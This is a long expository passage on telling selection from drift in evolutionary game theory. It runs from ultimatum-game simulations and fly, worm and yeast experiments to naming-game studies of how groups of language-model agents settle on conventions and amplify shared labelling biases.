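A different way to estimate selection strength is to simulate evolution and look for the values that reproduce how people behave. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) did this in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In experiments, offers average 30% to 50% of the sum, and the smallest offer that responders accept averages 20% to 35%.

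In the model, each of 100 players has an offer p and a minimum demand q, and plays everyone else in both roles. Reproduction follows the Moran process with fitness exp(wπ), where w is the selection strength. With probability u, a newborn gets a random offer and demand, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

A simple example shows why selection could favour turning money down. Suppose a fair type offers and demands 40%, and a stingy type offers and demands 20%. When the fair player proposes, the stingy one accepts and gets 40%, leaving 60% for the fair player. When the stingy player proposes, the fair one refuses, and both get nothing. The fair player therefore earns more than the stingy one when they meet, though each would earn more with its own kind. This is a coordination game with a tipping point at 40% fair players. For any fair type that offers and demands a share x, the tipping point against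 a stingier type is x, so the fairer type is the better invader when x is below one half.

Raising x lets a type beat more rivals, but by a smaller margin. Averaged over rivals with every possible share from 0 to 1, the advantage is proportional to 2x − 3x², which is largest at x = 1/3. Rand and colleagues find that this strategy is the most common when selection is weak and mutations are rare. With more mutation, many types are present at once and some responders are demanding, so a player does better by offering more than they demand. Once N × u exceeds 1, the most common offer under weak selection is (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and the most common demand is 1/(2 + Nu). With 100 players and a mutation rate of 2%, the most common offer is 37.5% and the most common demand is 25%.

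To fit the experimental averages, they ran simulations at mutation rates (u) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 across a range of selection strengths (w). Many pairs of u and w gave an acceptable fit, so the data did not identify a single best value of either. At higher mutation rates, selection had to be stronger to keep the averages in range. In separate simulations with u at about 0.06, the most common strategy was fair at w = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. At w = 100, the most common offer and demand were both one twelfth, the smallest value above zero that those simulations allowed.

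A fit of this kind shows that payoffs and chance can produce such averages without reputations or a built-in taste for fairness. It does not show that they did, and it does not measure w, because two adjustable numbers were used to match two averages. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, show that random mutation alone puts the average offer and demand at one half when selection vanishes, and that very strong selection puts both near zero. For any average in between, some value of w must therefore produce it.

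Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that the most common strategy in their simulations is fair, which drift around a selfish optimum would not explain. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer that much of this fairness comes from mutation. Random new strategies offer and demand one half on average, so they usually raise offers and demands in a stingy population. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let a mutant differ from its parent by at most 0.1, average offers and demands fell, and only much weaker selection brought them back to the experimental range.

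At such weak selection, the simulated populations differ from laboratory groups in other ways. With w and u both at 0.001, nearly everyone in a population plays the same strategy at any moment, and over time the shared strategy wanders across the whole range. In laboratory experiments, differences are large between people but small between groups. The models also predict that fewer people should hold higher minimum demands, but experiments do not find this. These mismatches are better evidence than the averages, and they count against the model.

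Rand and colleagues also tested two of their predictions on 140 people recruited online, who played a single ultimatum game for $0.40. Those who said it was unclear who in their daily life was successful, which the researchers took as a sign of weak selection, offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable, which was treated as a sign of high mutation, offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the model, but they give it only modest support, because two survey questions measure w and u very indirectly and the p-values were between 0.016 and 0.031 in one small sample.

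### Copying rules without takeovers

None of these experiments was designed to observe fixation, and they measured only the copying rule. The students played 25 rounds, but under the Fermi rule a neutral newcomer that takes over a group of 16 needs 30 on average, if everyone considers copying once per round. A defector's advantage would shorten the takeover, but spontaneous switching would then undo fixation almost immediately.

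According to the separate curves for cooperators and defectors, when defectors earn €0.48 more, 61% of cooperators and 22% of defectors switch strategy in each round, so such a group settles where about 27% of its members cooperate. Grujić and Lenaerts put the level of cooperation in earlier network experiments at 20% to 30%. In that range neither strategy disappears for long, so a fixation probability calculated from β = 1.20 describes an event that the participants' exploration prevents.

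Exploration declined as the students played. If the share of choices that imitation cannot explain had kept falling by 4% a round, it would have dropped below the 0.4% that the rare-mutation method requires after about 120 rounds. However, this estimate extends a 25-round trend nearly fivefold, and Grujić and colleagues found that spontaneous switching remained substantial to the end.

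## Experiments with living organisms

In the laboratory games with people, players kept bringing back the strategy that was dying out, so a group could not stay uniform for long. Inherited traits are better suited to studying fixation. A fly cannot change its eye colour by copying its neighbours, so a gene variant that disappears from a small population stays lost unless a rare mutation recreates it. Experimenters can also start dozens of identical populations and count how many become fixed for each variant.

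### Fruit flies and pure drift

*Genetics of Small Populations* (Stratton, 2011) describes the classic test of drift, which Peter Buri, a student of Sewall Wright, ran in the 1950s. Each of 107 populations started with eight male and eight female fruit flies, all carrying one copy of each of two variants of an eye-colour gene. Flies with two copies of the same variant had white or bright red eyes, and flies with one of each had light orange eyes, so Buri could count gene copies by looking at the flies. In each generation, he used the first eight males and first eight females in the sample as the next parents. By generation 10, some populations had lost one variant and some had lost the other, and by generation 19 many more had only one variant left.

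Drift should use up variation at a predictable rate. Among N randomly mating flies, two gene copies come from the same parental copy with probability 1/(2N). The average share of flies with two different variants, called heterozygosity, should therefore shrink by that fraction in each generation:

H_t = H_1 × (1 − 1/(2N))^(t−1)

The table compares Buri's averages with this formula for the 16 flies that were present and for an effective size of 9.2.

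| Generation | Observed | Predicted, 16 flies | Predicted, 9.2 flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| 15 | 0.216 | 0.321 | 0.229 |
| 19 | 0.183 | 0.282 | 0.183 |

The populations lost variation much faster than expected for 16 flies. Stratton obtained 9.2 by solving for the N that takes 0.5 in generation 1 to the observed 0.183 in generation 19, so the last row matches by construction. The fit in between is only fair, as the flies kept more variation than the 9.2 curve predicts in every generation from 3 to 14. The data from generations 1 to 10 imply an effective size of about 12, and those from 10 to 19 about 7. By a rough estimate, the difference between the two rates of loss is about twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

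Buri repeated the experiment with similar results. The tutorial for the `evolved` software package gives a total of 212 flasks. University of Mainz lecture slides (2013) compare data from a series of 105 populations with the neutral curve for 23 gene copies, or 11.5 flies.

Nobody knows exactly why the effective size was so low, but unequal family sizes would be enough to explain it. Stratton gives the formula N_e = (4N − 2)/(v + 2), where v is the variance in the number of offspring per fly. Random reproduction gives a v of about 2, and a v of 4.7 would give 16 flies an effective size of 9.2.

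To check that the two variants were equally fit, Buri kept populations of 1,000 to 2,000 flies with equal numbers of each variant and saw no systematic change over several weeks. This check was weak because a generation takes about two weeks. Six weeks would cover three generations, in which a 1% advantage would shift an even split by less than one percentage point. Such an advantage would have had little effect in the small populations, though, since with 18.4 effective gene copies it raises a variant's chance of taking over from 50% to about 55%. Even if Buri had followed all 107 populations until each had only one variant left, counting how many each variant took over would have reliably detected only an advantage of about 2.6% or more.

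The decline in heterozygosity does not show that the bag-of-balls model describes the fluctuations correctly at every frequency. Nené, Mustonen and Illingworth (2016), in *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis*, say that earlier tests, including Buri's, had too little data. They compared the model, in which random changes are largest near an even split and shrink near loss or fixation, with a simpler one in which the changes are equally large at every frequency. Genome data from fruit flies evolving in the laboratory fitted the bag-of-balls model better. In simulated data, however, telling the two models apart sometimes took 300 generations or more.

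Nené and colleagues estimated population sizes below the accepted 1,000 from the fly genomes. In their simulations, selection on some genes also lowered the estimates, because it adds to the changes in frequency that are interpreted as drift under the neutral model. A low estimate of effective size can therefore be a sign of undetected selection.

### Worms that arrive in twos and fives

Chelo, Nédli and colleagues (2013) used the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to test what happens to a rare newcomer with an advantage. Chelo describes the method in *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans*. It uses two inbred lines, and the invading line carries a gene that makes it glow green. The experimenter picks an exact number of glowing worms by hand and adds them to a plate of the other line. Every four days, a bleaching solution kills the adults but spares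 their eggs, and 1,000 of the larvae that hatch start the next generation. All the worms therefore reproduce at the same time in a population of constant size, as in the bag-of-balls model.

Theory predicts that most favoured newcomers disappear. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance that a single newcomer with a small advantage s takes over a large population as about 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in offspring number. In the bag-of-balls model ρ² is about 1, so the chance is about 2s. In the Moran process ρ² is about 2, so the chance is about s, consistent with the 9% calculated earlier for a 10% advantage.

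The Molecular Ecologist's *The "sieve" of selection—and of scientific discovery* (2014) reports that invading worms with a large advantage had died out after five generations in 37% of 35 replicates that began with two invaders. Invaders persisted more often when the invasion began with five.

To see how much of this reflects selection, suppose each invader leaves a random (Poisson) number of offspring, with average 1 + s. Let q_t be the chance that one invader's line has died out by generation t. The line is gone by generation t + 1 if every offspring's line dies out within t generations, so

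q_{t+1} = exp(−(1 + s)(1 − q_t)), with q_0 = 0

Lines that start together die out independently while they are rare, so if each line has probability q of being lost, the chance of losing both of two lines is q² and the chance of losing all of five is q⁵.

| Advantage s | Two invaders gone by generation 5 | Five invaders gone by generation 5 | Two invaders eventually lost while rare |
|---|---|---|---|
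| 0 | 54% | 21% | nearly always |
| 0.17 | 37% | 8% | 52% |
| 0.35 | 23% | 3% | 28% |

An advantage of about 17% reproduces the observed 37% rate of loss. But with 35 replicates, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 23% to 54%, so the extinctions alone are compatible with any advantage from zero to 35%. Neutral invaders would also survive better in groups of five, so that pattern is not evidence of selection. Chelo's method gets more from the data by also using the number of glowing worms in the surviving replicates. It simulates millions of invasions for each possible value of s and chooses the value that most often reproduces the observed counts.

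Chelo also writes that extinctions should be negligible once there are more than ln(2)/s invaders. By Haldane's approximation, however, a group of that size still has about a 25% chance of dying out, since (1 − 2s)^(ln(2)/s) ≈ 1/4, so a much larger group is safer.

Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the new variant was beneficial only while its frequency was below 5%, and that the two types could therefore coexist indefinitely. This matches a Snowdrift game with x* near 5%, or about 50 worms in 1,000. A variant that survives its first few generations would then increase to about 50 worms and stay near that number. Haldane's formula gives the chance of fixation only if the advantage lasts. Here it gives the chance that the variant becomes established, and fixation would be far rarer. Henrique Teotónio, one of the experimenters, said that they had proved Haldane's theory correct for the initial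 stages.

Two features of the design could bias the estimate of s. The effect of the glowing marker cannot be separated from that of the rest of the invader's genome, and picking worms by hand may injure them. Chelo suggests repeating the experiment with the marker in the resident line, and counts only generations 3 to 5, when any injury to the original worms should matter less. Jeremy Yoder, the biologist who wrote the account in The Molecular Ecologist, objected more broadly that we may learn little more from the experiment than from a computer simulation, because the experimenters forced the worms to follow the model's assumptions so closely.

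### Yeast that share their sugar

In the next two experiments, a cell's payoff depends on what other cells do. Baker's yeast can feed on sucrose by secreting the enzyme invertase, which splits it into glucose and fructose outside the cell. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, note that some wild strains do not make the enzyme. These "cheats" avoid the burden of producing it but still consume the sugar that others release.

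Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) mixed cooperating and cheating yeast in well-stirred cultures and found that the two types coexist, although their interaction resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cheats should take over. According to the conference abstract *Games microbes play*, rare strategies do better than common ones, which makes this a Snowdrift game. The abstract attributes the result to benefits that are not proportional to the amount of sugar.

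An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a cooperator keeps 1% of the glucose it makes and all cells share the rest, that growth is the square root of the glucose a cell gets, and that making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.01. If x is the share of cooperators, a cheat gets 0.99x of glucose and a cooperator gets 0.99x + 0.01. When 1% of cells cooperate, the extra glucose raises a cooperator's growth by 0.042, about four times the loss from making the enzyme. When 90% cooperate, it adds only 0.005, about half the loss. The two types grow equally fast at about 25% cooperators. If growth were proportional to glucose instead, the extra glucose would add the same growth at every x, and the same type would always grow faster.

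Gore told MIT News that the cultures reached the same equilibrium whatever mixture they started from. This is strong evidence of selection, because drift does not push cultures toward any particular mixture. Drift would also be slow among a million cells, typically moving an even split by only about 0.2 percentage points in 20 generations. Gore and colleagues confirmed the interior equilibrium but could not have observed fixation, which would take far too long in a coexistence game of this size.

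Glucose switches off invertase production in ordinary yeast cells, so they cooperate only when they compete against cheats, which is the best reply in a Snowdrift game. According to the abstract, spatial structure always helped cooperators, contrary to a theoretical prediction for Snowdrift games.

The equilibrium between two strains can change with population density. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* examines another yeast, in which cooperating cells form clusters that sink quickly and single cells cheat by attaching to them. The single cells grow faster on their own, but at low density they seldom meet a cluster and struggle to persist. At high density they meet clusters often and do better. The same 50:50 mixture can therefore favour different strains in a dilute and a crowded culture, whereas the models in the earlier sections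 assume that payoffs depend on frequency alone.

### Killer yeast and the tipping point

Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model*, built a coordination game out of two strains of baker's yeast. Each secretes a toxin that kills the other strain but not its own. The experimenters controlled how much toxin each strain made by adding galactose for strain K1 and copper for strain K2. If f is K1's share of the population and r₁ and r₂ are the strengths of the two toxins, their model is

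df/dt = f(1 − f)[r₁f − r₂(1 − f)]

This is the replicator equation for a game in which cells lose nothing when they meet their own kind (a = d = 0), a K1 cell loses r₂ when it meets K2 (b = −r₂), and a K2 cell loses r₁ when it meets K1 (c = −r₁). The formula for the interior equilibrium then gives

x* = r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

If K1's toxin is three times as strong as K2's, K1 wins when it starts above 25% of the population and loses when it starts below that. So even the stronger killer cannot invade from very small numbers.

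Giometto and colleagues measured r₁ and r₂ by growing each killer with a harmless strain that was sensitive to its toxin. They then used these values to predict the outcome of contests between the two killers, without adjusting any number to fit those contests. When the killers started in equal shares, with at least 13 replicates in each condition, K1 spread if r₁ was larger than r₂ and declined if it was smaller. They also mixed the strains in many proportions and measured K1's share 14 and 38 hours after the start. The share at which neither strain gained matched the predicted x* at every toxin level. As a control, they mixed two strains without toxins, and the shares stayed constant.

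At one galactose level, x* was close to one half, and cultures that started near it went in different directions. This resembles the finite-population prediction that a strategy starting at the tipping point takes over about half the time. But small differences between cultures, for example in toxin production, are a more likely cause than neutral drift. In a culture of a million cells with toxin strengths of about 0.1 to 1 per generation, random sampling can decide the outcome only if the culture starts within a few tenths of a percentage point of x*.

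On agar plates, K1's survival depended on whether its initial patch exceeded a threshold area. The experimenters spread a lawn of a weaker version of K2 and placed droplets of K1 on it. Every 48 hours they pressed the plate onto a cloth and the cloth onto a fresh plate, which moved the cells without changing their arrangement. Over 13 such transfers, every K1 patch that began smaller than 12 mm² died out, and all but one of the larger ones survived and eventually expanded. The larger patches shrank at first, as the two strains killed each other along the border and left an empty ring. A model with diffusing toxins and nutrients gave a critical area between 8 and 14 mm².

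A patch of 12 mm² covers about 0.2% of an ordinary nine-centimetre plate, so K1's overall share was far below any plausible x*. K1 could still win because cells meet mainly their neighbours, and inside the patch all the neighbours were K1.

Some exceptions arose because the cells evolved. The one large patch that kept shrinking contained cells that had become weaker killers. In another population, K2 cells that had become resistant to K1's toxin invaded the K1 patch again. Two-strategy models exclude such new variants, which appeared here within four weeks.

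### When a threshold is an illusion

An experiment can also suggest a threshold that does not exist. Bacteria and yeast with a raised mutation rate, called mutators, sometimes spread because they are more likely to produce a beneficial mutation and be carried along with it. In laboratory competitions, mutators seem to win when they start common and die out when they start rare. *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* shows with simulations that this pattern does not require frequency dependence.

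In the simulations, each mutator had about a 0.056% chance of founding a lineage that took over, however many other mutators were present. The chance of a mutator takeover was therefore about 5% with 100 mutators at the start and about 94% with 5,000. An experimenter who ran three replicates at each starting number would usually see the mutators lose all three at 100 and win all three at 5,000, and might mistakenly conclude that there is a tipping point in between.

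The experiments support a real tipping point for killer yeast but not for mutators. With a real tipping point, a strain that starts well below it declines steadily in every replicate, as K1 did within a day when it started well below x*. If success instead depends on rare lucky events, enough replicates will include some wins from low starting numbers. For the same reason, a comparison like the one between two and five worms cannot show that an invader does better alongside others of its type.

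### What a test of the one-third rule would need

None of these experiments measured how often a single newcomer takes over a whole population when payoffs depend on frequency, so they do not test the one-third rule or the prediction that successful takeovers by the stronger and the weaker strategy take equally long. Buri's fly experiment came closest to measuring fixation directly, but its populations started with two alleles at equal frequency and did not involve frequency-dependent payoffs. The microbial cultures were far too large for weak-selection predictions to apply.

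Killer yeast would suit a test because experimenters can set x* with galactose and copper. x* is below one third when K1's toxin is more than twice as strong as K2's. The large-population formula then gives a lone K1 cell a fixation probability of about 1/N + (r₁ − 2r₂)/6.

Suppose an experimenter could keep populations at 100 cells, with r₁ = 0.01 and r₂ = 0.0025 per generation. The tipping point would be at 20%, and a lone K1 cell would take over with probability 1.08%, compared with 1% under drift. Detecting this difference would require introducing single cells about 100,000 times. Stronger toxins would produce larger differences, but the rule would no longer apply. Chelo allows five minutes to count the glowing worms on one plate. At that pace, checking 100,000 populations once would take more than 8,000 hours.

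## Experiments with groups of language models

Researchers can restart a small society of language models as often as they like, so they can repeat a takeover 100,000 times, which is impractical with yeast. Tanaka, whose fixation formula appeared earlier, asks whether such a group agrees because of selection or chance.

Most of these researchers use the naming game. Two agents meet, each proposes a label for the same object, and each learns what the other proposed. No label is correct. Each agent chooses its next label based on its memory of recent meetings, so a group with no shared name can settle on one. All members of a group are normally copies of the same model and differ only in what they remember.

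Agreement in this game resembles fixation, but it is less final. An agent that has heard "Dog" nine times and "Cat" once may still say "Cat", so experimenters usually declare agreement when the share of a group's recent meetings that end in a match passes a threshold, such as 98%.

### Why agreement needs no preference

In Tanaka's model, introduced earlier for two labels, a listener moves its label probabilities a fraction α of the way toward the frequencies of the m labels that a speaker draws and sends. Suppose that there are K labels and that every agent starts with probability 1/K for each. If speakers sent their exact probabilities, nothing would change, because listeners already hold the same ones. Drawing labels at random breaks this tie. For example, suppose that there are eight agents and two labels, each message contains one label, and α = 1/2. If the first listener hears "Dog",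 its probability of saying "Dog" rises from 50% to 75%, and the group's average rises from 50% to 53.1%. The next speaker is then slightly more likely to say "Dog". "Cat" was equally likely to be drawn first and would have gained the same advantage.

Tanaka measures agreement by U, the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities. U is 1/K for an even split and 1 for full agreement. One message moves the group's average by α/N times the gap between the message and the listener's probabilities. Gaps in either direction raise U by their square, so from an even split the expected rise per interaction is

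(α²/(mN²)) × (1 − 1/K)

In the example this is about 0.002. Longer messages represent the speaker more accurately, which is why m is in the denominator.

If the agents stay similar to one another, the same reasoning gives the number of interactions needed to reach a chosen level U*:

t ≈ (mN²/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)]

Doubling the group size therefore quadruples the number of interactions. Neutral takeovers in the Moran process also take about N² steps, for a related reason. With α = 1 and one label per message, a listener adopts whatever it hears, which is the same random copying as in the reading group. The agents are no longer similar in that case, and according to Tanaka's exact expression for the change in U, the group converges about twice as fast as the approximation predicts.

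### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested these predictions on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents earned no points for matching. Their labels were meaningless five-letter strings such as "vokhg", listed in a new random order each time, and each agent saw the last ten labels its partners had used.

With three labels and groups of 2 to 32 agents, the early change in U fell roughly as 1/N² for both models, and the time to reach U = 0.9 grew roughly as N². For each model, a single fitted value of α described the runs at every group size. In groups of 24 GPT-4o agents, each of the three labels won at least one run. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, the early change shrank in proportion to 1/m as m, the number of labels per message, increased from one to four.

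The N² result is weaker than the others. Each point comes from five runs, and Tanaka stopped every run after 30N interactions and counted only those that ended above the threshold. For three labels, the formula gives at least 1.9N² interactions even when α = 1, which exceeds 30N in groups of more than 16. The slowest runs in the largest groups were probably excluded, so the measured times for those groups are likely to be too short.

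### From a lottery to a fixed winner

Now give speakers a slight bias that multiplies their odds of saying "Cat" by exp(h). Over N interactions, the average share p of "Cat" changes by about αh × p(1 − p), while sampling adds random variation with variance of about (α²/(mN)) × p(1 − p). The ratio of the two is the same at every p, as it is for a strategy with a constant advantage. This is why the chance that "Cat" wins from an even start has the form of the half-and-half formula, with mNh/α in the exponent. The exponent reaches 1 at a group size of about

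N_c = α/(m|h|)

Well below this size the winner is close to random, and well above it the favoured label nearly always wins.

For example, N_c is 50 when α = 0.1, m = 1 and h = 0.002. An otherwise undecided speaker then says "Cat" 50.05% of the time. "Cat" wins 54% of runs with eight agents, but with 800 it loses only about one run in nine million. A researcher questioning a single agent would need about four million answers to detect the preference.

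Tanaka's GPT-4o groups fit this pattern when they chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied in groups of eight agents, but "Cat" won every time in groups of 800. Selection here comes from a labelling bias rather than a payoff, and the source of that bias is unknown. "Dog" and "Cat" are ordinary words with many associations in a model's training text, unlike the five-letter strings.

The formula also assumes that speakers are usually undecided. If α = 1 and messages contain one label, each agent is certain of a single label after it listens. Multiplying its odds then has no effect, so chance determines the outcome even in large groups.

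### Biases that members do not show alone

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave each agent in a pair 100 points if the two chose the same letter and deducted 50 if they did not. With these payoffs x* is one half, so choosing the more common letter earns more points on average. The agents remembered five meetings, and their instructions described a two-player game without mentioning a group.

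Groups of 24 agents agreed on one of ten letters with all four models tested. If the letters were neutral, each would win about a tenth of the runs, but some won much more often, and the favourites differed between models. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With no memories, an agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin. After a match it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time.

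If agents followed this rule strictly, a group could never agree. When a Q and an M meet, both switch, so the pair still has one of each, and when two equal letters meet, neither switches. The number of M players changes only when an agent breaks the rule. If one agent keeps its letter and its partner switches, that letter gains a player. The model breaks the rule more often in favor of M. An agent that has matched on M and then meets a Q keeps M 15.9% of the time, while an agent that has matched on Q and then meets an M keeps Q only 6.4% of the time. By the third meeting, agents with the most likely histories chose M 56.3% of the time.

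Ten thousand trials are too few to rule out an initial preference of one percentage point, and Tanaka's formula implies that even a much smaller preference could decide the outcome in a large group. But the lopsided reaction to past meetings is far larger than such a preference, so it is the more likely cause. With 40 runs per condition, Ashery and colleagues could reliably detect a favored label only if it won at least about 69% of the time.

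Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated large groups without calling the model for every choice. An agent that chooses between two words at each meeting and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. They recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every memory, then simulated groups from this table. This allowed 1,000 runs per condition and groups of many thousands. The results agreed closely with those from groups of live models.

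Most of the word pairs were socially sensitive, and a group could strengthen an individual preference, reverse it, or create one where agents had been neutral. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the individual preferences were nearly identical.

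The favoured word won more often in larger groups. The table compares Flint and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African" with two simple extrapolations from the result for ten agents.

| Agents | "African" wins | If the bias acts like a constant advantage | If there is an off-centre tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.0% (fitted) | 72.0% (fitted) |
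| 100 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third column uses Tanaka's logistic form, in which the exponent grows in proportion to N. The last column assumes that agents favour the majority and that the tipping point lies slightly to one side of the starting mixture. The less favoured word then wins only if random early choices move the group past that point. Random fluctuations in the shares shrink like 1/√N, so the word's chance of winning falls more gradually with group size than it does under the logistic form. With 100 agents, "White" won 1.9% of runs, much closer to the tipping-point prediction of 3.3% than to the logistic prediction of 0.008%. A single constant advantage therefore does not describe a labelling bias well in a game that rewards matching.

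Flint and colleagues' theory for infinitely large groups gives a similar result. For most models and word pairs, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word is stable but more starting mixtures lead to the favoured one. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen, "Black" and "White"). Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" did not agree on a word. Agreement on either word was unstable, as in a Snowdrift game.

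The typical time to agreement in mid-sized groups grew like N ln N interactions rather than N². Antal and Scheuring found the same growth for coordination games. This growth suggests that the agents, unlike neutral copiers, favour the majority, but it does not show that they favour a particular word.

Groups did not always stay uniform either. Ashery and colleagues added agents who always used the other letter to groups that had already agreed on one. With Llama 3, one such agent in a group of 48 (about 2%) could overturn agreement on the weaker letter, while in one Llama 2 condition it took 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenting agents.

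### Chance, bias or reasoning

When a group of models agrees, its members may have pooled their evidence, amplified a shared bias or followed an early accident. Repeating the run at different group sizes can distinguish the last two. If the outcome is due to chance, the winner keeps varying at every group size, while a shared bias makes one winner more frequent as the group grows. Pooled evidence is harder to identify, because a naming game contains no evidence about which label is better. A useful test would need options that differ in quality, combined with the label swap described earlier.

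In *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later version of Tanaka's study, agents choose between municipal budget plans identified by neutral codes. Several plans are defensible, and no reward or correct answer favours one of them. Chance and bias can still decide the choice, so agreement on a plan would not show that the group had weighed it well.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that agreement in Ashery and colleagues' groups is spontaneous. They argue that the simulation code makes agents narrow their choices to the last matched word, which makes further matches likely. They also suspect that the models learned from published research how such games end. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what the set-up resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat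 it, and many predicted that the players would converge.

The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded the same year in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. They add that if agents always repeated their first successful word, different pairs would stay on different words and the group would not agree. The arithmetic of switching after a mismatch supports them, since an agent that applied the textbook rule perfectly would never help a group to agree.

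The reply is most convincing about which label wins, because a model could not have learned from any published study that M beats Q. It is less convincing about whether the models would favour the majority if they had not read about coordination. Testing the models on an invented game, as Barrie and Törnberg suggest, would address this directly.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, let each agent keep a list of words and asked the listening model whether to add the speaker's word to it. If the model said yes, both agents discarded every other word. In the classic game this happens only when the listener already knows the word, so the question did not quite match the rule its answer triggered. They acknowledge that different wording could also change the results, but they did not test any. In the classic game,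 agreement among N agents takes about N^(3/2) interactions. The exponent they measured varied with the model and with how randomly it chose its words, but they estimated it only from groups of 50 to 150.

In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) instead places 16 agents on each of eight networks, where every agent has three neighbours, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs Flint and colleagues' simulated agents on networks.

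The language models used in the naming games are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023; GPT-4o, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024; and the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. The favoured label changed from model to model, so the specific winners should not be expected to carry over to current systems.

### Copying success among model-written strategies

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, payoffs drive the copying of strategies. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models current in spring 2026, to describe strategies for three group games. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one. Each model then turned its descriptions into short programs, which played the games.

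In the Public Goods game, all players split the doubled contributions equally, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and 3% in a group of 64. In the Collective Risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the Common Pool game, heavy use depletes a shared resource.

The simulated population has 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After playing, each user compares payoffs with a random other user and copies that user's model and attitude according to the Fermi rule with β = 1. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible gap leads a user to copy only 73% of the time. Selection is still not weak in a population of this size, because a combination of model and attitude that starts with a single user and has a constant payoff advantage of 0.1 would take over with probability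 9.5%, compared with 0.2% under drift.

Takeovers do not last because users change their model or attitude at random, each with probability 0.25% per generation. This produces two or three newcomers every generation, about 1,300 times the 1/N² rate below which a population is nearly always uniform. Willis and colleagues therefore report average shares over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs per setting. Random changes favour neither attitude, so the Collective share would average 50% without selection.

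| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods, 4 players | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Collective Risk, 4 players | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Common Pool, 4 players | 61% | 56% | 12% |
| Public Goods, 64 players | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk, 64 players | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Common Pool, 64 players | 36% | 19% | 6% |

In groups of 64, selection favours the Selfish attitude in all three games, and more strongly as β rises. At β = 1, total payoffs were between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Groups of four sometimes consist entirely of Collective users, who then do well, and Willis and colleagues think this keeps the Collective attitude common in two of the games.

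In the four-player Common Pool game, collective users were in the majority at β = 0.25 but a small minority at β = 4, a reversal of the kind that Wu, García and colleagues found in games with several strategies. Total payoffs were still higher at β = 4 (94% of the range, compared with 83%) because the winners were Gemini's "Selfish" programs, which perform well in small groups.

Users in this simulation respond only to payoffs, so a departure from 50% reflects payoffs. But Willis and colleagues chose the copying rule and β, and no language model decided whom to imitate. The simulation also leaves out that real users may stay loyal to a brand or avoid the trouble of switching.

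## Historical and genetic records

English has only one history, so researchers cannot count how often "snuck" would displace "sneaked" if the change were repeated. They instead study how the shares of the two forms changed over time and look for a trend too large for the random fluctuations in those shares to explain.

### The frequency increment test

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, turned this idea into a simple test for gene variants. In the Moran process without selection, a share x changes over t generations by zero on average, with a variance of about 2x(1 − x)t/N. A rise of five percentage points is therefore more surprising from 5% than from 50%, and more surprising over one generation than over twenty. Dividing each change by √(2x(1 − x)t) puts all the changes on the same scale:

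Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time elapsed)

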